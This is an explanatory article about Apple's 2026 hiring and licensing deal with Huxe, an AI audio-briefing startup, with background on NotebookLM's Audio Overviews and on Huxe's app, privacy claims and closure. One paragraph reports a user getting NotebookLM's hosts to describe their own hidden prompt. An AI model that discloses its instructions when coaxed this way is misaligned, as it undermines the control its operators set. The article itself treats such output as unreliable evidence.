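# Apple's 2026 hiring and licensing deal with Huxe, the AI audio startup founded by former NotebookLM developers

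## What happened between Apple and Huxe?

Huxe was a small American startup that made a phone app for people who would rather listen than read. The app turned each user's email, calendar and chosen topics into a personal audio briefing. Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes founded the company in late 2024, according to AI Engineer's directory entry *Huxe*, and Martin was its chief executive. In 2026 Huxe shut down the app and reached an agreement with Apple.

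That agreement lets Apple offer jobs to certain Huxe employees and gives it a non-exclusive license to Huxe's intellectual property. *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reported both terms on October 9, 2026, the day the news came out, and noted that the deal is not a takeover.

The founders all came from the Google team behind NotebookLM, an AI research tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies. (Google renamed it Gemini Notebook in July 2026.) Much of NotebookLM's fame comes from Audio Overview, a feature that turns those documents into a podcast-style conversation between two AI voices. Vránová (2026), in *Apple licencoval AI podcasty Huxe od tvůrců NotebookLM*, describes Huxe as the same idea applied to personal listening. Liberatore, in *Huxe, how the app that generates an audio summary of the day*, describes it as neither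 a simple podcast nor a traditional voice assistant.

Huxe was tiny by Apple's standards. Vránová, citing the news site AppleInsider, reports that it had five employees, according to its LinkedIn profile, and about $4.6 million in funding. A deal this small would normally get little attention, and the founders' work on Google's NotebookLM probably explains why this one got more. Mendes (2026) mentioned it in the headline, *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, as did Levytam (2026) a day later, in *Apple Strikes AI Audio Deal With Huxe, Founded by Former NotebookLM Developers*.

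### Why a June agreement became October news

Apple did not announce the deal publicly. It became known because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated Apple as a "gatekeeper" under the DMA because the company controls an important platform. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about certain deals, and the Commission then publishes those deals in an online list of acquisitions.

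These notices become public after a delay. According to an article on MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition* page, the delay was four months for an earlier notice about the app-design tool Play. For Huxe, the date in the EU record is June 9, 2026, and the public learned of the deal exactly four months later, on October 9.

Reporters disagree about what happened on June 9. Rechsteiner and Vránová say Apple informed the Commission that day, as does Scott (2026) in *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Acqui-Hires Team And Licenses Technology From Personalized Podcast Startup Huxe*. But Bergmann (2026), writing in early November in *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe*, says Apple concluded the agreement itself that day. June 9 is more likely the date of the notice. The four-month wait makes sense if it began when Apple filed, and Osborne Clarke, a law firm that has reviewed these filings, describes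 the duty as one to report *intended* deals, so a company can file before any employees move. Apple and Huxe had presumably settled their terms by then, but the signing date is not public.

The app closed just before this. Huxe (2026) announced the closure on its website on May 21, with a timetable for the following week.

| Date | What happened | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Martin leaves Google; Spielman and Hughes join her in starting Huxe | Vránová |
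| June 2025 | Huxe opens the app to invited users | Vránová, Bergmann |
| September 2025 | Huxe opens the app to everyone | Vránová, Bergmann |
| May 21, 2026 | Huxe announces the closure and removes the app from Apple's and Google's stores | Huxe |
| May 28, 2026 | The service ends, at 10 a.m. Pacific time | Huxe, Rechsteiner |
| May 29, 2026 | The day Huxe set for deleting all user data | Huxe |
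| June 9, 2026 | The date in the EU record, on which Apple apparently informs the Commission | Rechsteiner, Vránová, Scott |
| October 9, 2026 | The deal becomes public and the first articles appear | Vránová, Rechsteiner |

The December 2024 date belongs to Martin alone; Vránová does not date the departures of the other two founders.

The app was open to the general public for only about eight months, so Apple was not seeking a long-established service. The closing announcement and the date in the EU record are only nineteen days apart. Huxe gave no reason for closing and told users in May only that the team was leaving for "new things." The app had been closed for more than four months when the deal became public.

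### Acquisition, acqui-hire and license

Most of the confusion about this deal comes from three terms that people use loosely. An imaginary startup called Wren can help distinguish them. Wren has five employees, an app that identifies birds by their song, a patent on the app's method, thousands of subscribers and a bank loan, and a large phone maker is interested in it.

In an ordinary acquisition, the phone maker buys Wren's shares from their owners. It then controls everything Wren has: the app, the patent and the subscribers' contracts. It also takes on a company that still owes the bank. The five employees still work for Wren, though any of them may resign. The phone maker can refuse to let a rival use the birdsong method. Apple made this kind of purchase in January 2026, when it bought Q.ai, an Israeli startup whose technology interprets facial movements. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Israeli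 AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) reports that Apple gave no price and that the *Financial Times* put the valuation at close to $2 billion.

An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to recruit a startup's staff, and Osborne Clarke likewise defines the term by the deal's primary purpose. In the Wren example, the phone maker wants the five people who can detect a wren in traffic noise and cares much less about the subscribers. It might arrange with Wren to offer them jobs. Those who accept would move to the phone maker, and Wren would keep its app, its patent and its loan, with few or no people left to look after them. A buyer may instead purchase the whole company for its engineers and then close the product, or it may acquire a few assets along with the staff. Apple did the latter with the AI company Pointable (Comte, 2025, *Apple reports acquisition of some staff and assets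 of AI company Pointable*).

A non-exclusive license gives permission to use intellectual property, such as inventions, code or designs, while leaving the owner free to use it and license it to others. With such a license, the phone maker can build Wren's method into its phones without risking a lawsuit from Wren. Wren still owns the patent, so it can keep selling its own app and can license the method to a competing phone maker. The phone maker could prevent that only by getting an exclusive license or buying the patent.

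A buyer has good reason to want both the hiring and the license. Engineers who change employers do not bring the right to reuse their old employer's code, and a buyer with only a license may lawfully use the method but does not employ the people who know why it works. Together, the hiring and the license give the buyer much of the practical value of a small software company, while the owners keep the company itself.

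Apple's agreement with Huxe combines hiring with licensing. Scott calls it a "reverse acqui-hire", a label some reporters use when one company hires another's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Mendes and Vránová call it an acqui-hire, but all three describe the same hiring and licensing terms.

A more serious disagreement is over whether the deal's legal form matters. Vránová relays a warning from AppleInsider that calling it a license may be mere legal semantics, and that in practice Apple has acquired Huxe. The warning has some merit, because a startup with no product on the market and five employees, some of whom may be leaving, has little left to own. But the form still has consequences. If the deal is really a license, Huxe's owners keep the technology and Apple cannot stop them from licensing it to someone else, a possibility Vránová also raises. It is unclear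 whether anyone would want such a license without the people who wrote the code.

### The sources behind the story

Little about the deal is public. The main source is a short entry in the Commission's list of acquisitions, which gives the two terms and little else. It does not identify the employees to whom Apple may offer jobs, and Rechsteiner could not tell from it whether anyone had already moved. Bergmann found no price. The list's name is also misleading, because readers who see Huxe under "acquisitions" will naturally assume that Apple acquired it.

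The other first-hand document is Huxe's farewell notice of May 21. It is good evidence for the dates of the closure, since the company set them itself, but it does not mention Apple. Any link between the closure and the deal is an inference reporters have drawn from the timing.

Everything else is press coverage. Scott credits MacRumors with the first report, which seems to be the general understanding, although other sites published soon after. Rechsteiner's article appeared at 14:42 Swiss time on October 9 and links to the Commission's list. Mendes published later that day, Levytam on October 10, Scott on October 11, Vránová on October 13 and Bergmann on November 4.

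Most of this confirmation goes back to the same few lines of the EU entry. Vránová credits Mendes for her wording of the entry, AppleInsider for her staff count, and MacRumors for her remark that the entry contains no employees' names. Rechsteiner, Scott and Bergmann don't quote anyone at Apple or Huxe about the agreement. The six articles that say Apple received a non-exclusive license are therefore closer to one source than to six. The later articles are more useful for background, such as the launch dates and the funding, which reporters could find without the EU entry.

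The headlines call for more caution than the articles. AppleInsider's *Huxe's AI tools for creating podcasts from a prompt* (2026) describes Apple as buying the technology, which goes further than a non-exclusive license. Bergmann's headline says Apple is getting both the team and the technology, but according to the article, nobody has said who is moving to Apple.

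## What had Huxe's founders built at Google?

Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes were known mainly for NotebookLM, especially its Audio Overviews, which spread across social media in the fall of 2024. Martin led the product and Spielman led its design. But a different group at Google started the audio feature, and Google's speech researchers developed the synthetic voices. Apple would therefore get only some of the people behind NotebookLM's success by hiring Huxe's whole team.

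### How NotebookLM began

NotebookLM started at Google Labs, the division where Google tries out new AI products. In 2022 Adam Bignell, an engineer there, was working on Talk to Small Corpus, a program that let people question a language model about a small set of documents. Whittemore introduces him as NotebookLM's founding engineer in *A Conversation with NotebookLM's Founding Engineer*. Martin sat next to him, and in an October 2024 interview, Latent Space's *How NotebookLM Was Made*, she recalled seeing a use for the program at once. She had worked full-time during college and would have liked a textbook she could talk to when she was tired after work.

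Steven Johnson, the author of 14 books, had long wanted software that would help him organize his research and think, and Google Labs recruited him to help build it. Martin watched him work and concluded that the product should give ordinary people some of his research habits. Gartenberg (2025) reports in *The inside story of building NotebookLM* that four or five people built the first prototype part-time in six weeks. Google showed it in May 2023 as Project Tailwind and released it in July as NotebookLM. Yang reports in *The inside story of NotebookLM’s breakout success* that the team was still only Martin, Spielman, Johnson and five engineers at that point.

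NotebookLM differed from other AI tools by relying on the user's own documents, an approach its builders call source grounding. If a tenant uploads her lease and her building's rules and asks whether she may keep a dog, NotebookLM finds the passages about pets, answers from them and cites them so she can check the answer. A general chatbot without those documents can only tell her what leases usually say.

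This was hard to do well in 2023 because language models could process only a few pages at a time. The software had to search the documents for relevant passages and pass only those to the model. In 2024 Google introduced Gemini 1.5, a model that could process far more text at once, and NotebookLM improved a great deal. By that October a notebook could hold 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each, which Martin said was still too much for the model to process at once.

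### Who did what

Martin's job was to decide what the product should do. She ran a Discord community that had 65,000 members by October 2024, and used it to learn what people wanted and what had broken. She also removed features that few people used, and kept the first version of Audio Overviews to a single button even though users were asking for more controls. In Sequoia Capital's *Google NotebookLM’s Raiza Martin and Jason Spielman on Creating Delightful AI Podcast*, another interview from that fall, she admitted to inventing deadlines to make the team ship faster.

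Spielman designed the interface. He told Sequoia Capital that keeping the user's sources visible in a panel on the left was an important choice, though he called it almost a happy accident. He also thought the single button did much to make the audio popular, and said his grandmother had figured it out over the phone without any explanation. The three-panel layout that Google introduced in December 2024 came partly from him, according to heise online's *Google*, a news article about the founders' departure.

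Hughes's part is harder to describe. In her farewell message, Martin called him "a true 10x engineer", Silicon Valley slang for someone who does the work of ten, but that praise doesn't show that he built the audio or any other particular feature.

The origins of Audio Overviews are better documented, and they mostly involve people other than Huxe's founders. Simon Tokumine, a product director at Google Labs, said on Google's podcast that the feature grew out of one of his prototypes, most of which had failed (the full conversation is in Google's *NotebookLM elevates your understanding of anything*). Usama Bin Shafqat, the engineer who appeared with Martin on Latent Space, built much of the software that turns text into a conversation. He said his group developed it outside NotebookLM and did not at first expect it to end up there. Johnson also said, in Scientific American's *Will AI Audio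 Replace Podcasts?*, that another team had made an impressive audio demonstration that was not part of any product.

It is fair to say that Martin and Spielman turned Audio Overviews into a successful product, but not that Huxe's founders invented them. Martin sometimes says "we" when she describes the early experiments with voice, which can make the feature sound like her team's invention. In context, she gave Bin Shafqat more credit, likening him to the head chef of the show. Her team did help shape the feature. For example, she suggested that the hosts introduce themselves, and Johnson decided that they should have no names. NotebookLM also gave the audio a home it had lacked, where people had already gathered documents they cared about.

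Bin Shafqat stayed when they left. He was still a NotebookLM engineer in July 2025, when he co-wrote *What’s new in NotebookLM* (Wang and Bin Shafqat, 2025), Google's announcement of a video feature. Tokumine and Johnson also stayed into 2025.

### How documents become a conversation

Bin Shafqat's group tested the audio on very dull material, including city council minutes. A resident might, for example, upload minutes in which the fourteenth of twenty items is a plan to close a popular road. People who worked on the system have confirmed the following steps, at least in outline.

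Gemini is instructed to pick out whatever is most interesting in the minutes and explain it in an engaging way. Johnson told Scientific American that it is also instructed to use helpful metaphors when a subject is complicated. The audio will probably include several minutes on the road closure and leave out the approval of last month's minutes.

NotebookLM's podcast generator produces an outline, revises it, expands it into a detailed script, critiques the script and then makes changes. Johnson described this process in an interview quoted in Willison (2024), *NotebookLM's automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective*. Tokumine later described much the same cycle, with several AI agents working together on the script. He said that when users wait five minutes for an episode, nearly all of that time goes into the writing.

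One host stands in for the listener and asks questions, while the other explains. Tokumine said that each has a detailed personality, because without one the hosts sounded like an average chatbot. Bin Shafqat added that people get bored when two speakers agree about everything, so the script includes differing opinions and holds some information back. For example, one host might say early on that drivers are in for a surprise, but not reveal until later which road is closing. It is unclear whether the version Google released uses one model to write both parts or two that take turns. Bin Shafqat said only that the team had tried both.

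**Adding hesitations.** The system then adds pauses, interruptions and "ums", which linguists call disfluencies, to the script. Johnson placed this step at the end of the writing process. Latent Space's written introduction attributes the disfluencies to the audio model alone, but Bin Shafqat corrected this in the interview, saying that the text signals where a laugh or a pause would make sense and the audio model also imitates human breathing and intonation. His account deserves more weight because he built this part. The hesitations also give listeners time to absorb what they have just heard.

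**Generating the speech.** *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, October 2024) describes how Google's model turns a script into speech. The model receives a script with markers showing where the speaker changes. It predicts a long series of tokens, small units of compressed sound, much as a language model predicts words, and a decoder turns them into audible speech. Two minutes of dialogue takes more than 5,000 tokens. The researchers first trained the model on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. They then refined it on a much smaller set of unscripted conversations between voice actors, with real hesitations, which taught it to switch reliably between two voices.

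The model could generate those two minutes in under three seconds on one of Google's AI chips. At that rate, generating the speech for a ten-minute episode would take about fifteen seconds, which is consistent with Tokumine's remark about what takes up the five minutes.

Outsiders had already worked out some of this. In September 2024, Willison guessed that the voices came from SoundStorm, an earlier Google research project. He was nearly right, as Borsos and colleagues confirmed a month later that the newer model built on SoundStorm. Guesses about the hidden instructions are less certain. Willison reports that one user got the hosts to describe their own prompt, including a profile of an ideal listener who values efficiency. A Reddit user inferred that the prompt instructs the hosts to behave as human podcasters at all times. Tokumine's comment that the hosts role-play "almost as real people"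 supports the Reddit theory somewhat. But a language model can make up a convincing description of its own instructions, so neither account is reliable evidence of the prompt's wording.

Google has also changed the speech step since the founders left, so some of what Martin and her colleagues knew about the 2024 system is now out of date. The Decoder's *Google expands "Audio Overviews" to 75 languages using Gemini-based audio production* reports that Google began moving to audio generation based entirely on Gemini in 2025, when it extended Audio Overviews to about 75 languages.

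### How accurate was the audio?

Source grounding works less well in a lively conversation than in a written answer. Johnson acknowledged this to Scientific American. He recommended the text features, which give citations, to anyone who wants the most factual result, and described the audio as more entertaining and "a little bit looser."

Allison Parshall, the magazine's reporter, tested it on a dense physics paper about nuclear clocks, a subject she had just covered. She was surprised that the episode got the broad outline right, but about two-thirds of the way through, it gave two minutes of what she called nonsense about the study's implications. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, listened to an episode about one of her own papers and found a subtler error, in which the hosts described a small case study of a Brazilian language as a major experiment. Someone who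 had not read the paper would have had no reason to doubt them, especially since they sounded so confident.

These two anecdotes from 2024 don't give an error rate, but they show a weakness in the format. That weakness matters more when the source is a person's own email or calendar, because a mistake stated confidently could mean a missed appointment.

### From viral feature to Gemini Notebook

Martin said NotebookLM was growing steadily before Audio Overviews arrived in September 2024, and much faster afterward. On December 13, *NotebookLM gets a new look, audio interactivity and a premium version* (Johnson, 2024) reported that millions of people were using the tool and had generated more than 350 years of Audio Overviews in three months. At about ten minutes each, that is roughly 18 million episodes. Many were probably experiments that nobody finished listening to, so the figure is better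 evidence that people tried the feature than that they kept using it.

NotebookLM kept growing after the founders left. After Google added dozens of languages in April 2025, the number of Audio Overviews created each day doubled in two weeks, according to Gartenberg. The number of users doubled a few weeks later, when the mobile app came out. By July 2026 Google was reporting more than 30 million users and over 600,000 organizations. All these figures come from Google, which does not explain how it counts a user.

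Google announced NotebookLM's new name, Gemini Notebook, on July 16, 2026. The tool remains a separate product, but people can also open their notebooks in the Gemini app. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) said notebooks would soon appear in Google Search's AI Mode as well. Google also began giving each notebook a secure cloud computer, where the tool can write and run code to analyze the user's data.

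Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* lists four formats for Audio Overviews. The original two-host Deep Dive is still the default, but users can choose a single-speaker summary of under two minutes, a critique of their own work or a formal debate. The feature supports more than 80 languages, and English speakers can interrupt the hosts to ask questions. Google still warns that the audio may contain mistakes. Audio is also no longer the tool's obvious main feature, since the tool now makes slides, mind maps and, since March 2026, elaborate animated videos (Google, *New ways to customize and interact with your content in NotebookLM*, 2026).

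### Why the founders left

In December 2024, about three months after Audio Overviews came out, the three founders announced that they were starting something new together. Martin had been at Google for five and a half years, Spielman for seven and a half and Hughes for more than eight. AI Engineer's *Raiza Martin* dates all three departures to that month, though heise online wrote at the time that some of them might not leave until the new year.

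About seven months later, Martin gave her reasons for leaving in O'Reilly's *Raiza Martin on Building AI Applications for Audio*. She called it a personal decision for each of them, and said that AI was taking off and they wanted to find out what working at a startup would be like. This fits what she had told Latent Space while still at Google. She said she liked starting products from nothing, had nearly quit each time she changed departments, and had been thinking of starting her own company before she joined Google Labs.

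Heise online suggested another possible motive, that the founders had perhaps enjoyed building NotebookLM but did not want to help commercialize it. Google had just announced a paid version, which fits that explanation, but Martin's farewell message was warm about both the team and the product. Spielman's and Hughes's reasons are less clear, since the fullest explanation comes from Martin speaking for all three.

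Her next step was still a little surprising, because in October 2024 she had said that audio attracted people to NotebookLM but that they generally stayed for its other features. She thought the whole workspace could become a very big business, but "maybe the audio by itself, not so much." Yet she was already drawn to more personal uses of audio. She kept a daily journal by talking to an AI model, and one of her favorite examples from NotebookLM's users was someone who ignored a busy group chat all weekend, then turned it into an Audio Overview for Monday's drive to work.

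## What did the Huxe app do, and how did the company develop?

Huxe's first product was a chatbot for businesses. After a company connected services such as Salesforce, HubSpot, Zendesk and Slack, its staff could ask questions about the customer records and internal messages stored there. The founders were also building dashboards on top of the chatbot to show useful information before anyone asked. Martin describes this period in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 839 transcript* (2025), a podcast interview from October 1, 2025, soon after the audio app's public release.

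The chatbot went viral on LinkedIn, and companies began asking for pilots. This response made the founders question whether they had left Google to build that product or had jumped into something too quickly. Martin joked that going viral on LinkedIn was a reason to reconsider. The founders dropped the chatbot and tried other ideas, probably two by Martin's recollection, before settling on audio. Like the chatbot, the audio app connected to users' existing accounts and offered information before they asked for it.

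Huxe raised a modest $4.6 million from investors including Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google Research. Leo Laporte, one of the podcast's hosts, took Dean's investment as a sign that the founders had left Google on good terms, and Martin agreed. EMARKETER's *AI brain drain* had treated their departure as a possible loss of talent for Google. AI Engineer puts Huxe's reported funding at about the same total when it closed in 2026, so the company apparently raised no later round, or at least announced none.

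Spielman made up rules for the name. It had to have four letters, one of them an X, do well in search engines, and have a .com address the company could buy. Martin liked "Huxe" partly because Aldous Huxley is one of her favorite authors, though she tried not to mention him because people found the association dystopian.

### Why the founders chose audio

Martin explained the choice in her interview with O'Reilly. The Data Exchange published what appears to be the same conversation as *From NotebookLM to Audio Companions* on August 14, 2025. At the time, only invited users could try the app.

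Martin said Huxe began with the team looking for moments in an ordinary day that could be more enjoyable. She thought about when she used TikTok, often while standing in line, and the team settled on the commute.

Martin also wanted Huxe to avoid the problems she saw in other voice products. She had owned many smart speakers but used them mainly as timers. Owners can't see what a speaker without a screen can do, so most learn only one or two commands. ChatGPT's voice mode could do far more, but Martin told TWiT that users still had to think of a topic, start talking and keep the conversation going. Huxe would talk first, so a listener could press Play and treat it like the radio, speaking up only when something was interesting or confusing.

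This is a sensible answer to the smart-speaker problem, but it made the product harder to build, because Huxe had to guess what users wanted rather than wait for them to ask.

### What the app could do

The app had four main functions, and they needed quite different amounts of personal data.

| Function | What the listener got | What Huxe needed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily briefing | A summary of the day's events, email and news, about five minutes long | Chosen topics and, for the personal parts, access to email, calendar and location |
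| DeepCast | A short podcast that answered one question | The question and a web search |
| Live station | Updates on one subject, with new material at each visit | A typed description, or sources such as websites, RSS feeds, Reddit forums and X accounts |
| Interruption | An answer from the hosts, who then went on with the program | The microphone |

The daily briefing was the favorite feature, which surprised Martin, who called listening to email "such a weird paradigm." She said people liked it because everyone is drowning in information.

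DeepCasts were closest to what NotebookLM did, except that the user supplied a question instead of documents. In its App Store listing, Huxe gave the example of asking for the history of Victorian architecture. The app searched for material and turned it into a spoken explanation, so the listener didn't have to read search results.

A station covered a subject that kept changing. Huxe offered many ready-made stations, mainly to give people ideas for their own. One covered the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's posts on X. Users could combine several sources, but Martin said most people preferred to type out what they wanted. One father made a station about his child's school so that he would stop missing events. Martin's favorite, Tokenomics, followed the prices AI companies charge for their models, which mattered to her because she was paying them.

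IoT For All's *The AI News App That Talks to You—and Listens Too*, a review from around the end of October 2025, describes Huxe's "live" stations as round-the-clock feeds that update whenever the user tunes in. This suggests that Huxe produced new audio when someone tuned in, rather than running thousands of broadcasts all day even when no one was listening, which would have been very expensive.

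Listeners could interrupt by pressing a button and speaking. Martin said the most common request was to go deeper into a subject, but people could also ask for a simpler explanation or change the topic. She sometimes interrupted her pricing station to say that she only cared whether Anthropic had become cheaper. Many new users did not understand the button. Martin's team renamed it many times because people kept asking why an app for listening had a microphone, and Jeff Jarvis, another of the podcast's hosts, said it had confused him too.

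Martin reported that people mostly listened at first and interacted more the longer they had used the app. She took this as evidence that they were discovering a valuable feature. She may be right, since some users told her so, but the increase may also have appeared because people who disliked talking to the app left early. She gave no figures that would separate the two explanations.

### One morning briefing, step by step

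Suppose a woman named Nadia installs Huxe in fall 2025. She has a dentist's appointment at noon today, a flight to Denver tomorrow, and an inbox with a message from her sister, a film newsletter and a shoe ad.

**Connecting the accounts.** Nadia links her email and calendar, which is easy if she uses Google or Outlook. (Laporte used neither and never connected his.) Next, as Liberatore describes the setup, she can edit a list of suggested topics and choose whether to share her location and allow notifications. She keeps cinema and removes philosophy. The whole process took less than five minutes when the technology site ZDNET tested it, according to Trend Hunter's *Morning Podcast Briefings*.

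Huxe reads the accounts and tries to select what Nadia would want to hear. Martin said much of this work happened over time and out of the user's sight, including building a picture of who the listener was, what they liked and what else they might like. The dentist appointment and the flight are easy choices because people seldom put things they don't care about in a calendar. The inbox is harder because the message from her sister, which belongs in the briefing, arrives as an email just like the one about shoes, which doesn't.

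**Looking things up.** Huxe also uses information from outside Nadia's accounts. It adds the local weather and searches for news about her topics. Martin gave checking a flight as another example. The app could look up a delay using only the flight number, so it would not have to tell an outside service that Nadia was going to Denver. If the film newsletter looks interesting, Huxe includes the news in it instead of only telling Nadia that it has arrived.

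**Checking and writing.** Huxe compares its findings for accuracy and freshness and looks for conflicting sources. Then it writes a script for Nadia alone. Martin thought competing apps went wrong here by treating the job as simple research followed by simple production. In her experience, writing for "an audience of one" was harder, because the script had to suit a particular person.

**Speaking.** Commercial voice models turn the script into speech, usually a conversation between two hosts. Nadia can choose their voices from a long list. Huxe had tried programs with more than two speakers, but almost nobody selected them. The company worked on getting good results from other developers' voice models rather than training its own. Martin said the choice of voice made a real difference because some voices were better at news and others at sports or science.

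Nadia presses Play while she brushes her teeth. She can look at cards that change with the subject, read a transcript, speed up the audio, or put the phone down. When the hosts mention Denver, she can interrupt to ask whether she will need a coat.

The order of the middle steps is a reconstruction from Martin's interviews, which leave out the most important technical details. She would not tell TWiT which language models Huxe used. She said only that people were wrong to assume they all came from Google and that nearly every model on the market was good for something. She also did not explain how the app ranked emails, how it checked accuracy, or how much of a briefing was ready before the listener pressed Play. Unlike Google's speech researchers, Huxe published no description of its system, which is normal for a small startup but makes it hard to judge how much original technology it had.

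### How Huxe differed from NotebookLM

Huxe sounded like NotebookLM, and its interactivity was not new. Android Magazine's *If you love NotebookLM, then you will also love this application* (2026) calls interactivity Huxe's most impressive feature but notes the resemblance. Google's *Understand anything, anywhere with the new NotebookLM app* shows that NotebookLM listeners could already tap a Join button to question the hosts.

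The larger change was that Huxe selected the material instead of the user. A tenant who uploads her lease to NotebookLM knows which document the answer will come from. With Huxe, she might learn that the water will be off on Thursday from a landlord's email she hadn't opened. This is the best case for the idea, since she might not have known to ask about the water. But because she didn't choose the material, she also has no easy way to notice what the app left out.

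Huxe also had to keep its audio current. Unlike an Audio Overview of a lease, which stays correct until the lease changes, a briefing that mentions a noon appointment is out of date by one o'clock. Huxe promised in its App Store listing that everything would update in real time and nothing would repeat. Avoiding repetition requires the software to track what each user has already heard.

For this to work, Huxe needed ongoing access to private accounts. Uploading a document shares one file, but connecting an inbox shares every message that arrives later, including those from people who have never heard of Huxe. The access was optional, and stations and DeepCasts worked without it, but people who refused it missed much of what made the app different. The newsletter Monday Motivational Minute's writer waited a month before connecting email and calendar, then found that it "completely changed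 my experience for the better." One enthusiastic user proves little, but many people who never wrote about the app probably hesitated too.

### Speed and running costs

A conversation needs quick answers, and Martin told O'Reilly that the team was always trying to reduce latency, the delay between a request and the response. She wanted model makers to let a model look things up while the speech was being generated, so that a listener who asked about a flight would not have to wait for one task to finish before the other began. She also wanted more voices, languages and accents. Huxe was available only in English.

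Running the models on the phone might have reduced the delay and kept more data private. Martin found the idea interesting but said it became difficult once an app needed both a language model and a voice model. She said most developers would go back to using commercial models over the internet. She did not say how long Huxe's users waited.

Those commercial models were expensive. AI companies usually charge by the token, and Martin agreed when Jarvis suggested that tokens had become Huxe's main cost. Moving the product to a different model took the team about a day, and she said they had done it "many, many, many times." Being able to switch this easily helps a small company because it can follow falling prices and is not tied to one supplier.

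Huxe had no income from its users to offset these costs, because the app was free and had no paid tier or advertising. Martin did not want to charge too early because she would learn less about how people behaved. For example, a paywall might have stopped people in the first few days, before she could find out that they interacted more after weeks of use. She also found that some people listened several times a day for very long periods, because the voices kept them company while they worked. These were presumably Huxe's most devoted users, and if each new program cost the company money, they were also its most expensive.

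Martin had an idea for advertising, though she said it was perhaps too far in the future. Huxe could use a person's listening history to generate an advertisement for them and play it between two segments. For example, a coffee company would provide only the product and the offer, and a cold brew drinker in Palo Alto would hear about a local discount. She thought people mostly dislike advertisements that are irrelevant to them. Some listeners might have been less comfortable with the idea if the app was also reading their email, although Martin did not propose using email for advertising.

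### How far could listeners trust it?

Paris Martineau, the podcast's third host and an investigative journalist at Consumer Reports, asked how Huxe dealt with the danger that confident voices mislead people. Martin replied that the team had faced the same question at NotebookLM. Huxe used the checking step described above, and its audio hosts would mention different perspectives when the sources presented them. She said the drawback was that a listener might have to hear the whole program to get all of these perspectives. Someone who turned it off halfway could hear only one side.

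At the time of the interview, Huxe also gave listeners no links to the original sources, a serious gap in an app that drew on the open web. Without citations like those in NotebookLM's written answers, a person who heard a claim on a Huxe station in October 2025 would have had to search for its source. Martin said that retrieving clean links had been harder than expected and that Huxe would probably add them in the next month or so. She had not yet heard complaints from journalists about the use of their work, but she considered links and citations the first step toward giving them credit.

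After Martin left the call, the hosts disagreed about how much to worry about errors. Laporte said he had not noticed anything false. Martineau replied that he might not notice, because language models' mistakes are hard to spot if you don't already know the right answer. Jarvis pointed to Martin's experience with source grounding at NotebookLM, but Martineau objected that a station like Tokenomics depends on a web search.

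Martineau had the better argument. Searching the web gives a model sources, but the sources may be wrong or the model may summarize them incorrectly. Neither Huxe nor the reviewers measured how often the app made mistakes, so the only evidence against Martineau's argument is Laporte's good experience and Martin's description of the checks.

Ben Lorica asked Martin in the O'Reilly interview whether an app that learned people's tastes would trap them in a filter bubble, a feed that only confirms their existing interests and opinions. Martin admitted that she did not have the correct formula. She preferred to select material by relevance rather than decide what people ought to hear, and she wanted to give them controls to say what they liked and why.

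### What happened to the private data

Martin told TWiT that Huxe did not store users' email or calendar data or train models on it. The app retrieved the information in real time and presented it to the user. In the earlier O'Reilly interview, she had said that Huxe chose outside models whose providers did not train on the data it sent them.

She had also told O'Reilly that Huxe stored what she called a context layer in its own application to remember users from one day to the next, and that it passed as little of this context as possible to outside models. That is compatible with "we don't store your email" if Huxe discarded Nadia's emails but kept a note that she likes films and has a sister. Such notes could still be revealing, so the statement may have reassured some users more than it should have.

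Huxe declared in the App Store that it might collect contact information, user content, identifiers, usage data and diagnostics, all linked to the user's identity. The categories are broad and developers fill them in themselves, and "user content" could mean only the questions people typed or spoke. The declaration does not contradict Martin, but it confirms that the company held identifiable data about its users.

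Martin was more cautious about the microphone. Smart speakers listen constantly for a wake word, which many people find creepy, so Huxe users had to turn the app on themselves. She called this clunky in some ways and hoped to move gradually toward something "more ambiently on," but was not sure consumers were ready.

### Reviews and popularity

Reviewers generally liked the app, especially its sound. Liberatore found the voices natural and the rhythm like that of radio, and Android Magazine compared the result to a real podcast. IoT For All was particularly impressed by DeepCasts and found even the weather reports almost charming.

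IoT For All's criticisms were more informative because they concerned work that Huxe had taken over from the user. The reviewer found the calendar summaries often helpful, but the email summaries were inconsistent and sometimes included unwanted promotions. The reviewer also wanted more control over which news sources the app used. Both complaints suggest that Huxe was better at producing audio than at selecting what to cover, which was the harder and newer problem.

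The podcast hosts were divided. Laporte enjoyed making stations but found the AI voices "a little cringy," as he did NotebookLM's. Jarvis could imagine using Huxe to get through complicated research papers and ask about the parts he didn't understand. Martineau said she would not use it, except perhaps for newsletters unrelated to her work.

Huxe kept adding features after the launch, including Apple CarPlay support, which suited commuters, and the option to include a user's X account in the daily briefing. Android Magazine recommended the app on April 28, 2026, about three weeks before the company announced it would close.

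Huxe does not seem to have published a total number of users, and Martin did not know how many stations people had created. In October 2025 the company's Discord community had just over 4,000 members, while NotebookLM's had reached 65,000 a year earlier. The App Store listing shows an average rating of 4.6 out of 5, but from only 269 ratings.

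## Why did Huxe close?

The only reason Huxe gave in its closing notice of May 21, 2026, was that "the team is moving on to new things." The company did not mention money or competitors in the notice.

Installed copies of the app kept working for a week after Huxe removed it from the stores. That was little notice for people who used it every morning, but Huxe could close quickly because it had no paying subscribers to refund.

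Outsiders have since suggested that larger companies had copied the idea, that a free app cost too much to run, or that Apple had already made the team an offer. More than one of these could be true.

### What happened to users' data

Huxe promised to delete all user data on May 29, eleven days before the date in the EU record. Nothing public suggests that Apple received anyone's emails or calendar. The terms that Bergmann and Rechsteiner report do not cover user data. Apple could get the code that Huxe used to read calendars without getting what was in them.

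Huxe may also have had less to delete than users feared, if Martin was right that it did not store email or calendar data. TWiT's *Can AI curate your perfect daily briefing*, a summary of her podcast interview, says only that Huxe did not store data permanently, which leaves open whether it kept temporary copies. The notes Huxe kept about each user were probably among the most personal information it had to delete.

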